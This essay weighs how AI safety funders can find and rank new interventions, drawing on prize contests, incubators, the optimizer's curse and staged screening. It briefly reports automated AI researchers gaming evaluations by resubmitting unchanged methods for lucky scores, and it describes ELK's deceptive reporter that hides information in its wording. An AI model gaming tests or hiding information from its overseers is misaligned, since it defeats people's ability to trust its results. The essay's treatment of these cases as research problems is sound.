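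Tao calls checking the counterexample "extremely quick" in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding it was very hard. A search through rules of this form would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once, far more than the coefficients it could adjust, so Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer-checked proof to the day of the announcement.

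This result is strong evidence that models can do more than rearrange what people have already published. It is weaker evidence that they can choose good interventions, because bad ideas do almost no harm when there is a reliable test. A model can make thousands of failed attempts at a counterexample without anyone having to read them.

Using a model to propose more interventions helps an unreliable assessor only if she can also lower her false-positive rate. Suppose one intervention in 10,000 is excellent, and she always recognises it but also mistakes 5% of the others for excellent. She will approve the excellent one and about 500 others from 10,000 candidates. If a model writes 100,000 candidates, she will approve ten excellent ones and about 5,000 others, so anything she approves is no more likely to be excellent than before.

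A counterexample also stays correct regardless of what people do later. But Tao told Patel that an idea's fruitfulness depends partly on the future and on what other people adopt, so nobody can grade it objectively in isolation. An AI treaty is an extreme case, because its value depends on who signs it, whether they comply and how the technology changes.

Some interventions include a question that a computer can answer, such as whether a training method makes a model less deceptive on several tests. A funder could pay people to design good tests and let models search for methods that pass them. The tests need protection, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner caught their automated researchers cheating in 2.4% of attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method that might score higher by chance.

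Once a problem is that well defined, others may solve it quickly. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a mathematical problem can now trigger a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. A safety funder would usually be glad if someone else solved her problem, but such secrecy would leave more interventions off her list. Models that search for methods to pass existing tests will also not address a failure that nobody has described, because nobody can design a test for it.

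## What open calls, prizes and incubators have produced

Before language models could write plausible research proposals, organisations that wanted new AI safety ideas had to ask people for them. Several did from 2017 onwards, usually offering money, and some published the submissions. The organisers found capable people and some useful work, but few promising ideas that were new to them.

### What contests attract

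In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, offered prizes for progress on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to give honest answers about what it knows. In ARC's standard example, a camera guards a diamond. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

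Suppose a thief steals the diamond and hides the theft with a screen that shows it still in place. A good reporter answers that the diamond is gone, because the predictor has computed this, while a bad one answers that it is safe, because a person watching the video would think so. Both give the same answers whenever people can check them, so ordinary training can't distinguish between them. Entrants had to propose a way of training that would produce the good reporter.

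The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, according to its own index of its work. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000.

ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had listed so far, even though they might not work. For example, many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI system with some task, since true answers contain useful information. ARC pointed out that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, and gave the simple version of the proposal an honourable mention. Other entrants won prizes for versions that limited the choice of words and required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC thought a reporter might still hide information in its answers about things nobody could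 check, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

ARC's rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* also made winning harder over time, because each entry had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already posted. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes for eight people, out of 30 proposals. If the final totals include that round, about 24 of the remaining 167 proposals won a prize, so the success rate fell from 27% to 14%. Later entrants may also have been less able, and ARC says its standards shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

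Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC was surprised by how similar the entries were, and could sort about 90% of them into its main families of proposals. The repetition suggests that more entrants of the same kind would have added few new broad approaches, but some of it may have arisen because ARC gave everyone the same description of the problem and the same list of failed solutions.

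A much broader call had a similar result. The Future Fund used money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to support projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) offered $5,000, or more in exceptional cases, for any idea that the fund liked enough to add to its public list. The fund received almost 1,000 submissions, about twice as many as it had expected, and spent $50,000 on seven prizes of $5,000 and 15 honourable mentions of $1,000.

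The organisers planned to add six of the ideas to the list and thought they would probably merge two of them. Three of the six were about AI: a supplier of datasets for alignment research, a service that would collect high-quality human judgements for the same purpose, and realistic stories about how the present might lead to a world with advanced AI. The honourable mentions included tools that let outsiders study a powerful model without being able to leak it, as well as payment and legal protection for people who report extreme risks at work.

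The organisers didn't think any idea was exceptional enough for a larger prize. They already knew most of the ideas they liked, and the main benefit was a reminder of something they had forgotten or a clear written explanation. This somewhat surprised them. They were happy to have run the experiment, but it had taken a lot of work and they hadn't decided how often to repeat it. They could never test their enlarged list properly, because FTX collapsed that November and the fund closed.

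The contest would probably have produced much the same results whether there were few good new ideas to find or many. The fund advertised on the EA Forum, whose readers had read much the same work as the organisers. It preferred concrete proposals, which are much easier to write for a familiar project than for one nobody has tried. Judges with hundreds of entries to read may also find it easiest to recognise good ideas they have seen before.

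Contests can also draw fewer entries over time. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes four rounds that drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and produced 17 winners. The listed prizes add up to $60,000, although the page gives a total of $50,000. The fourth round had the largest prize fund but the fewest entries. The problems noted then were a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time.

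Open Philanthropy ran an open call outside AI to find new ways of helping people, and gave its top prize of $25,000 to an entry on organophosphate pesticides and other chemicals that damage the nervous system. The funder stressed that a prize didn't mean it endorsed an entry's claims. The comparison with ARC is partial, because Open Philanthropy could check the winning entry's claims against existing research on the harm these chemicals do, whereas ARC had to judge training methods for models that did not yet exist.

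### Paying people to look for new agendas

A funder can pay people to develop ideas instead of buying finished ones. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, opened an incubator called Refine. It was a three-month, fully paid fellowship for people who wanted to find, formulate and get funding for new conceptual approaches to alignment. Conjecture wanted to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own.

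Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the incubator's five participants had produced a research idea radically different from established approaches. Two were pursuing research ideas of their own, one was still working on an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

The organiser gave three reasons. Conjecture had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so it was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also lacked something independent research requires, such as the ability to generate ideas or tolerate insecure work. Finally, the programme should have begun with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws. Participants instead spent much of the time discussing two of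 the organiser's concepts and getting feedback on their own ideas.

By other measures Refine did well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. One observer thought the organiser's verdict too harsh, because even a perfectly run programme should be expected to produce very few new directions, and three months was clearly too short. With only five participants, Refine's result rules out only a very high success rate. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time, and even with a 45% chance each, all five would fail about one time in 20.

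Conjecture did not plan another cohort. Other programmes had begun training alignment researchers, and the organiser had come to doubt the goal of creating researchers with new agendas, since it leaves them to work out what would solve the problem. The organiser preferred to work on that directly.

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, brought together 30 participants to look for better ways of framing the alignment problem. The organisers set no targets and told participants that nobody would judge them on output. The participants didn't believe this at first and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Eventually the organisers told them plainly that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything they could finish in a month.

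The reasoning behind this is sound, since people who need results within weeks will usually adopt an existing framework rather than take the time to invent one. But without a target, nobody can tell whether the seminar worked. Participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These scores show that participants valued the month, but they don't measure whether it led to new research directions. The organisers could find out more by asking the same 30 people in two or three years what they are working on and where the idea came from.

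### Many shots on goal

The software consultancy AE Studio chose to test neglected ideas itself. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which it published in 2023, lists ten ideas, including studying how the brain produces empathy, using brain-computer interfaces to help alignment researchers think, and lobbying governments to fund alignment. The company also invited ideas from outsiders and promised small prizes for the best, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

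The argument for this strategy is that many unlikely ideas can add up to a likely success. If each of *m* independent approaches has a probability *p* of being crucial, then

chance that at least one is crucial = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each approach independently has a 1% chance of working, 100 approaches give a 63% chance that at least one works, and 1,000 give more than 99%. The company offers this as a simplified model, and the 1% is only an illustration. At 0.1% each, 100 approaches give about a 10% chance. The approaches are also unlikely to be independent. If 50 of them assume that results from today's models will hold for far more capable ones, all 50 could fail if that assumption is wrong.

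Staff time also limits how many approaches the programme can test. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an outside summary of the programme, estimates that about 15 full-time staff work on it. If each approach took one person a year, testing 100 would take them almost seven years. Even if each of the ten approaches on the original list had only a 1% chance of being crucial, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was.

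At least one idea from the list, a vague analogy with empathy, became an experiment. People who feel empathy represent themselves and others in partly similar ways, and the company wanted to give language models the same property. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes the method. The researchers ran a model on two prompts, one referring to itself and one to somebody else, and measured how much its internal activity differed. They then trained the model to reduce the difference and used a text scenario to test whether it would deceive. Training three models five times each took only about 65 minutes, so the experiment is quick to repeat. However, a short text scenario can't show whether the method would restrain a much more capable model.

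Marc Carauleanu, who co-wrote the paper, had won $5,000 from the Future Fund for the proposal about datasets. A contest can therefore help a funder find people who will later have other ideas, a benefit that a count of winning entries would not show.

Many researchers share AE Studio's view that the field is too narrow. AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The respondents generally did not think current research covered the plausible approaches well or was on track to solve alignment before AI could match people at most tasks. More than 55% agreed that the field should draw on more disciplines.

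But when the same researchers rated existing directions, they were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, which were already popular, and less enthusiastic about theory. These answers are compatible, because people can believe a list is incomplete without knowing what to add. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer the popular areas because progress there is easier to measure and more prestigious. Wentworth's account of the field is similar.

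AE Studio had an interest in the answer, since it was already promoting neglected approaches. It recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each completed survey. One critic suspected that the respondents were mostly junior and not very involved in the field. The company replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This answers the objection that they were outsiders, but researchers who think the field is too narrow may still have been more likely to take part.

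### From a long list to a launched project

In 2023, three Rethink Priorities researchers spent about 100 hours narrowing roughly 300 ideas to 20 projects that might lower existential risk, and the organisation documented the whole process. About 20% of the ideas came from the researchers' own brainstorming and the rest from other people, some of whom responded to a public call.

The researchers first spent about two minutes scoring each idea on several weighted factors. One or two trusted people in each field then looked at the best and picked out any that seemed especially good or bad. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The team then chose 20 to publish, leaving out some of its favourites because they were confidential, sensitive or unusually risky. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists the criteria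 as potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness and how easily someone could run a pilot.

Eleven of the 20 projects concern AI directly, including better security at leading AI companies and a database of AI accidents. The team thought most of the ideas it considered were not its own, and for many of the 20 it named organisations already doing similar work. The list was therefore more a way to find unlisted options or revive known ones than to invent new ones. One suggestion was a much larger alignment prize, worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars and advertised widely outside the field.

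Two of the Future Fund's prize-winning ideas also reached this list. Rethink Priorities credits Gavin Taylor with suggesting support for independent researchers, and an entrant called Pablo with suggesting independent evaluations of past grants. It adds that others had also suggested each idea. The contest may have helped spread the ideas, but they would probably have been available without it.

The team estimated that there was about a 40% chance it would drop any given project after another five to ten hours of investigation. Under Rethink Priorities' 2023 strategy, it planned to spend 65% of its effort that year on finding ideas and founders and helping projects start. Rethink Priorities told potential donors that the team's main goal was to help launch one very promising project by the end of November.

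In December, Snodin reported in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* that the team had run one project internally and hoped to launch another externally in early January. Some of the team's other work became public proposals, including one from Rethink Priorities for a group that would analyse scenarios for AI safety strategy. Rethink Priorities later stopped listing staff under existential security and explained that its AI work had moved to another internal team and to outside projects it supports. Even if the external launch went ahead, about 300 ideas had led to only two projects by early 2024. The team dropped most of the ideas within a few minutes, but finding founders and building the projects took much of the year.

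Interest in such lists has revived because funders expect far more money to reach AI safety. *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (2026), by Austin Chen of Manifund, refers back to the Future Fund's lists. Six of its schemes are about recruitment and careers, including a single interview whose results many organisations could use. Many others copy an institution that works elsewhere, such as a Nobel Prize, a research journal or a charity evaluator. Chen warns that the schemes range from very promising to "completely harebrained" but doesn't indicate which are which, so readers have to score them themselves. He also invites people to join Surplus, Manifund's planned software incubator, which is too new to have a useful record.

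### What a surviving idea costs

Some of the published figures allow a rough comparison:

| Attempt | Received | Kept | Recorded cost | Cost per idea kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 entries | 17 winning entries | $60,000 in prizes | $3,500 |
| ELK prize | 197 proposals | 32 prize-winning proposals | $274,000 in prizes | $8,600 |
| Future Fund competition | Almost 1,000 ideas | 6 ideas for the list | $50,000 in prizes | $8,300 |
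| Rethink Priorities list | About 300 ideas | 20 published projects | 100 hours of staff time | 5 hours |
| Refine | 5 participants | No radically new agendas | 15 months of participants' time | No figure possible |

An idea "kept" could be a detailed algorithm or a paragraph about a project that already existed, so the last column can't show which method is best. The Rethink Priorities figure is also low because the team expected to reject more ideas later. If it spent another five to ten hours on each of the 20 projects and 12 survived, each survivor would have taken 17 to 25 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner used for safety researchers, each would have cost $2,500 to $3,750.

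The contest figures exclude the organisers' time and the entrants' unpaid work. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he hadn't been on its board. He spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals and was not excited about them as a way to make real progress on alignment. If the 197 proposals took 20 hours each, the total was almost 4,000 hours, worth about twice the prize money at the same rate. Most entrants probably spent less, but a contest can still take up a lot of researchers' time without the funder noticing.

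The cost of an idea that is new to the funder must be higher, but nobody has published a count of those. If the "several" ELK entries with something new numbered five, each cost about $55,000 in prizes. That could still be a bargain, because a funder with $40 million to spend would recover the $274,000 if the contest made her budget 0.7% more effective. But none of these organisations has measured whether its new ideas improved anything.

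The newest large call, the Alignment Project from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), pays for research rather than descriptions of it. In 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants, chosen from a shortlist of 101 and more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute and partners such as OpenAI and Microsoft have £27 million available, which would average £450,000 per project if it all went to these 60. The call probably reached far more institutions than the forum contests did, but the number of grants doesn't show how many projects are new kinds of work and how many extend existing research.

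It is also hard to tell what any of these efforts caused, because none had a comparison group, such as similar researchers who received the same money without being asked for new ideas. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one recipient estimated that they would have been half as likely to think of their idea without another person's earlier comment. The contest may have prompted that exchange, or it might have happened anyway. Organisers are also more likely to write about successes than failures (Conjecture's candid account of Refine is an exception), so the published attempts may look better than a typical one.

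A funder could learn more from her next call if, before it opens, she listed every idea she already knows or expects to hear within a year. She could then count the submissions that weren't on the list and check later which of them had led to anything. Pablo's proposal for independent evaluations of past grants would provide some of the same evidence. Rethink Priorities included it among its 20 projects but wasn't sure it was worth doing, because the few people able to judge old grants well might do more good by making new ones.

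## Comparing new ideas with established ones and deciding when to stop

A successful search leaves the funder with candidates at very different stages of development. Researchers may have studied outside testing of AI models for years, while a proposal from last month's contest fits on one page. If she scores both and picks the one with the higher score, she will too often pick the one she knows less about, and it will usually do less good than she estimated.

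### Why the winner disappoints

Every score depends on both a candidate's real value and luck. Suppose three candidates are equally good, and each score is off by a random error that averages zero. No single score is biased, but the highest belongs to the candidate with the luckiest error, so on average it is too high by 0.85 of the error's standard deviation. With 30 equally good candidates, the excess grows to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

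*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the highest will, on average, be disappointed. The effect shrinks as the candidates' true values get further apart. A 2007 correction to the paper covers three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimation error, the funder picks the best candidate 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, more than twice the figure in the original paper. If the spacing is three standard deviations, she picks the best 98% of the time and overestimates by only 0.07.

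A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If every score is equally noisy, the top candidate is still the best bet, and the funder only has to expect less from it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal, such as finding the best option or estimating how much the chosen one will achieve.

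When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest can mean choosing a worse option. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* invented a game to show this. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each lid gives an estimate of how many are inside. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the one marked 60 gets five fewer than the first box holds.

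### Pulling scores towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score towards the average, and to move the noisy ones furthest:

adjusted score = average + α × (score − average)

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (error spread ÷ true spread)²)

The two spreads are the standard deviations of the scoring errors and of the candidates' real values. α is the share of a candidate's lead over the average that is likely to be real, as in the formula for choosing among several candidates.

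Suppose candidates are worth 50 points on average, and their true values have a spread of 10 points. Many people have scored a fellowship programme, but only one has scored a proposal for insurers to cover AI companies against the theft of their models and set the companies' security rules.

| Candidate | Score | Error spread | α | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships for new researchers | 65 | 5 | 0.8 | 62 |
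| Insurers who set security rules | 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 56 |

The insurance proposal leads by 15 points on raw scores. After the correction it trails by six, and it would have needed a raw score of 110 to tie.

titotal's blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* simulated a choice among 30 charities with the same two values of α. Half the charities were well evidenced and half were speculative, and the two kinds were equally good on average. The charity with the highest raw score was speculative 93% of the time, although the best-looking well-evidenced charity saved nearly twice as many lives as the best-looking speculative one. The choice between those two was right about 30% of the time before the correction and 75% after it.

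The correction works so well there because titotal set both spreads. A real funder never sees true values, so she has to estimate α, which she can do by asking two people to score the same candidates independently. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals α for a single scorer. In AI safety, Baig and colleagues' researchers initially agreed on only 53% of their comparisons between AI-written proposals. For normally distributed scores, that means a correlation of about 0.09, and averaging four such scorers would raise α only to 0.29. Real candidates may differ more in quality than proposals from a single model, which would make α higher. But shared mistakes also make scorers agree, so the correlation is an upper limit on α.

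The funder also has to assume an average score for new ideas. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated experiments in which a similar correction removed the bias when the assumptions about the true values were right. A wrong assumption matters most for rough ideas, because with an α of 0.2, four-fifths of the weight goes to the assumed average. If the funder thinks new ideas are worth 60 points on average instead of 50, the insurance proposal rises to 64 and beats the fellowships again. Two careful people can therefore disagree about a proposal because they assume different averages, and discussing the proposal's details won't resolve that.

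These difficulties may explain why GiveWell doesn't apply the formula. According to titotal, it relies instead on close scrutiny and specific discounts. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

Heavy tails complicate the comparison further. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, the near-miss scheme scored 28 and outside testing 23. If candidates average 20 with a true spread of 2 points, and the error spread is 4 for the scheme and 1 for testing, the corrected scores are 21.6 and 22.4. The scheme is then probably worse than testing, but it has about a one in three chance of being better and a small chance of being more than a hundred times better. When the funder averages the amounts of good instead of their logarithms, the scheme's expected value is about twice that of testing.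 That result depends on the far end of a distribution nobody has measured, so it is a better reason to investigate the scheme than to give it the whole budget.

### Screening in stages

Scores are easier to compare when the candidates have had the same amount of scrutiny, but scrutinising everything thoroughly would take too long. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, or CEARCH, looks for neglected problems where donations would do a lot of good, and examines them in up to three rounds. A problem passes to the next round only if the estimated cost-effectiveness of working on it is at least ten times that of a top GiveWell charity. One problem that went all the way was high blood pressure, which governments can reduce by getting people to eat less salt:

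| Round | Work | Estimate, as a multiple of a top GiveWell charity |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | One week of reading | 300 |
| Intermediate | Two weeks, with expert interviews | 80 |
| Deep | Four weeks, with interviews and sometimes surveys or modelling | 30 |

In *Shallow Report on Hypertension*, CEARCH's founder, Tan (2022), expected the first figure to fall, possibly by a factor of ten or a hundred. CEARCH published the figure of 80 after the second round, and Tan's final report gives 30. The three figures don't describe exactly the same work, because the first covers lobbying for a salt tax and the later ones add other policies.

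CEARCH says it uses the cut-off because shallow research tends to make problems look better than they are, so a problem that looks poor after one week is unlikely to look excellent after seven. Tan explains that closer study reveals more steps at which a plan can fail, but usually uncovers only small extra benefits. The optimiser's curse adds to the overestimation, because only problems with high scores go forward and some of those scores are high by chance.

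This reasoning covers upward bias in the estimates. Random errors also push some good candidates below the cut-off, and nobody looks at those again. A funder can check for this by sending a few randomly chosen rejects through the next round. If one of them does well, the cut-off is too strict.

The shallow round is also too slow for a long list. *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, a profile by Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator that helped launch CEARCH, reports that the group listed 650 problems, researched about 20 and singled out three. One researcher would need more than 12 years to spend a week on each of the 650. Tan had hoped a day or less per problem would be enough, but found that it didn't produce a reliable estimate.

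Most of the selection therefore happened before the first round. CEARCH chose its first three problems out of interest, and Tan expected fungal disease to come out best, then nuclear war, then asteroids. Asteroids came first and nuclear war last, though none of the three reached the cut-off. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be wary of using intuition to decide which ideas get a week.

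A funder who keeps the scores from every round can eventually work out how much to discount a new idea's first score. If a dozen candidates have lost four-fifths of their estimated value on average between the first round and the last, she can divide a new idea's first score by five before comparing it with the score of a well-studied one.

### Reserved money and small trials

A pass mark creates another problem. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that a pass mark for raw scores admits too many of the noisier candidates, while corrected scores admit too few of them if the mark is high. With the same figures as in the insurance example, and a pass mark of 65, the shares are:

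| Type of candidate | Really worth at least 65 | Pass on raw score | Pass on corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| Rough | 6.7% | 25% | 0.04% |

The funder can't tell which rough ideas are excellent, so rejecting each one is sensible. But she approves one rough idea in 2,500, when one in 15 deserves approval.

One way round this is to reserve part of the budget, say 5% (or $2 million of a $40 million budget), for proposals outside the list. These would compete only with one another, so they wouldn't have to beat candidates with years of evidence. If the reserve's projects did half as much good per dollar as the ones they displaced, the funder would lose 2.5% of her total impact. She should be able to carry unspent money over, because if she had to make a fixed number of awards, she would have to fund poor proposals in a weak year. Rethink Priorities reports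 that several of its most influential lines of work began with money that donors hadn't tied to a project. However, it wrote this while asking for more such money, and it didn't say how many of the other projects it funded this way achieved little.

The reserve can also pay for small trials, mainly to gain information. Suppose the funder has $1 million, and her best listed project does one unit of good per $100,000. A new idea has a 10% chance of doing five units per $100,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing, so on average it is half as good. If she has to choose today, she should fund the listed project and get ten units.

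She could instead spend $100,000 on a trial that shows whether the idea works. One time in ten it does, and her remaining $900,000 produces 45 units. Otherwise she spends it on the listed project and gets nine units. The average is 12.6 units, so the trial is worthwhile even though the idea will probably fail.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the trial is. If it misses a fifth of good ideas and wrongly passes a fifth of bad ones, the average falls to 10.3 units, barely better than no trial. A trial is worth more when it guides more spending. With $10 million to spend, even this inaccurate trial would raise the total by about 13%.

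GiveWell made such a grant when it gave Resolve to Save Lives $700,000 for salt reduction work in China, which Tan describes as exploratory. GiveWell can measure changes in salt use and blood pressure, but AI safety trials often measure only an early step towards preventing harm. A near-miss reporting scheme with three companies would show whether the companies report anything, but not whether the reports prevent a disaster.

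Before paying for a trial, the funder should write down which results would change her decision. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists this among the questions that researcher Dane Sherburn asks about a project. Sherburn also asks whether feedback will come within a day or a week, and how easy it would be to leave the project if it fails.

### Checking for harm

The trial calculation assumed that a bad idea only wastes money, but some ideas would do damage. Rough ideas are more likely to be harmful because fewer people have looked for their side effects. The usual scores can also hide potential harm. The five-point scales in the 2025 survey let respondents say that an area wouldn't reduce risk, but not that it would increase risk.

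Sherburn also asks whether a project could make AI systems more capable and so increase the risk it is meant to reduce. A better way of finding a model's hidden abilities might do this, because developers could use it to improve their products. The funder should also ask whether a published description would help an attacker, and whether a failed attempt would spoil later ones. If the first near-miss reporting scheme leaked a company's report, other companies might refuse to share anything for years. Someone who doesn't stand to gain from the project should answer these questions before the trial starts, because even a trial could leak a report.

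Having many funders makes this problem worse. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful idea, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 65%. In effect the most optimistic funder decides, just as the most optimistic bidder wins an auction. Before supporting an unusual proposal, a funder should therefore ask whether others have turned it down, and why.

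### The case for keeping to the list

A funder could accept all of this and still be right to add nothing to her list. The first reason is that new projects take time to find staff, methods and partners, which listed projects often already have. One incubation effort started with about 300 ideas and had produced at most two projects after a year. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, slow work may achieve nothing. A reader of Tan's report estimated that lobbying for taxes on sugary drinks would keep only 0.6% of its cost-effectiveness if only the first five years of benefits counted, and 3.9% if only the first ten did.

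A short deadline raises the standard for new ideas but doesn't rule them out. Suppose each year brings a 20% chance that further work becomes useless. A listed project that takes one year has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and a new one that takes three years has a 51% chance, so the new one has to be about 1.6 times as good. If the yearly chance is 50%, it has to be four times as good. The value of interventions is heavy-tailed, so a new idea could be that much better. Some new ideas, such as limiting how much data leaves a building each day, may also be quick to carry out. A funder can look up how long earlier additions to her list took to produce a first result. If most took longer than the time she thinks is left, she should keep to projects that are already running.

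Another argument is that the field lacks people to carry out ideas. *Feedback wanted* reports conversations with 20 researchers at a 2025 AI safety conference, half of whom named lack of time as their main constraint. Several mentioned money or the difficulty of finding exceptional people, but a shortage of ideas wasn't among the repeated complaints. Adding projects to the list doesn't help if nobody is free to run the ones already on it.

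But researchers who are busy with a project may not notice that a better one is missing, so their answers are weak evidence about the value of new ideas. Some new interventions would also use people the field doesn't employ now, such as insurers or hospital managers. Idle money and people are more useful evidence. If funded projects can't fill their posts for months, that suggests a shortage of people. If capable applicants keep turning down listed projects, or funders return money because they can't find good proposals, the field is more likely to be short of ideas.

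Shared lists also help funders work together. Funders using the same list can see which candidates nobody supports, avoid paying twice for the same work and compare results. A donor or board can also check whether a funder followed her own ranking. If she could add a favourite at any time, she could justify almost any grant. Tan defends CEARCH's approach on similar grounds, arguing that 1,000 evaluations by one organisation with one method are more useful than 1,000 by 1,000 people.

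These benefits require a common method and a list that stays fixed during each round of scoring. Between rounds, funders can add to the list and publish the reason for each addition. If the list never changes, everyone who uses it may overlook the same things. Funders can compare their grants and rejections to find out whether this harm outweighs the benefits. Accidental duplication and abandoned listed projects mean that they need the list more. If they have made nearly identical grants and all rejected the same unlisted proposals without examining them, they are relying on it too much.

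Ranking known ideas before searching for new ones can help a funder find better new ones. *Feedback wanted* describes how its author scored 130 of their own ideas for contributing to AI safety and ruled out about 90% of them. Most had seemed fine at first but turned out to be "actually pretty bad upon further inspection". *Feedback wanted* reports that the exercise helped its author generate better ideas afterwards, because each new one could be compared with those already scored.

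This is a good argument for scoring first, but not for closing the list. The author completed the most urgent tasks in the first half of 2025 and still had 12 on the shortlist, because new ideas had replaced them. The argument also rests on the impression of one person, who both produced and scored the ideas. Seeing a ranked list may instead lead people to imitate what is on it, as the word "bakery" did in Gettys's experiment. A funder could test this by showing the ranking to half of her contributors before they write and to the rest afterwards. If independent assessors prefer the best ideas from people who saw it before writing, she should rank before each search.

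Finally, the known options may be very good. One of CEARCH's readers argued that effective altruists have looked for better causes since the movement began, and haven't replaced their main ones because those are hard to beat. That would be a strong reason to stop searching if the alternatives had received a fair examination. The funder can check how many unlisted candidates got as much scrutiny as the listed ones. Her list deserves a lot of trust if 50 did and none came close, but it has hardly been tested if only two did.

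### When to stop

Weitzman's rule is to stop when the expected improvement from another candidate is worth less than the cost of finding it. A funder will rarely know either figure well, but she can stop adding candidates for now if any of these conditions holds:

- *A new candidate would come too late.* Even a good one couldn't be ready before the money has to go out or before the harm it addresses is likely to occur.
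- *The assessors can't keep up.* They already have more promising candidates than they can score properly before the decision.
- *Suggestions have become repetitive.* Fewer than about one in ten is new, including those from outsiders who haven't seen the list. She should count at the level at which she makes grants.
- *New candidates no longer reach the shortlist.* If none of the last 20 did after correction for noise, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If none of the last 60 did, it is probably below 5%.

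The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, and a funder with a large budget should set it lower. The last condition also depends on a fair comparison, so she should count only ideas that have been through a later round of screening or a trial. With an α of 0.2, hardly any rough idea will reach the shortlist, however good it is.

When the person setting priorities stops searching for new interventions, she should set a date for reopening the list. She should also name the events that would make her reopen it sooner, such as a new kind of AI system or an accident that no listed intervention addresses. If she closes the list in January and reopens it in July, she loses six months of searching if she stopped too early.
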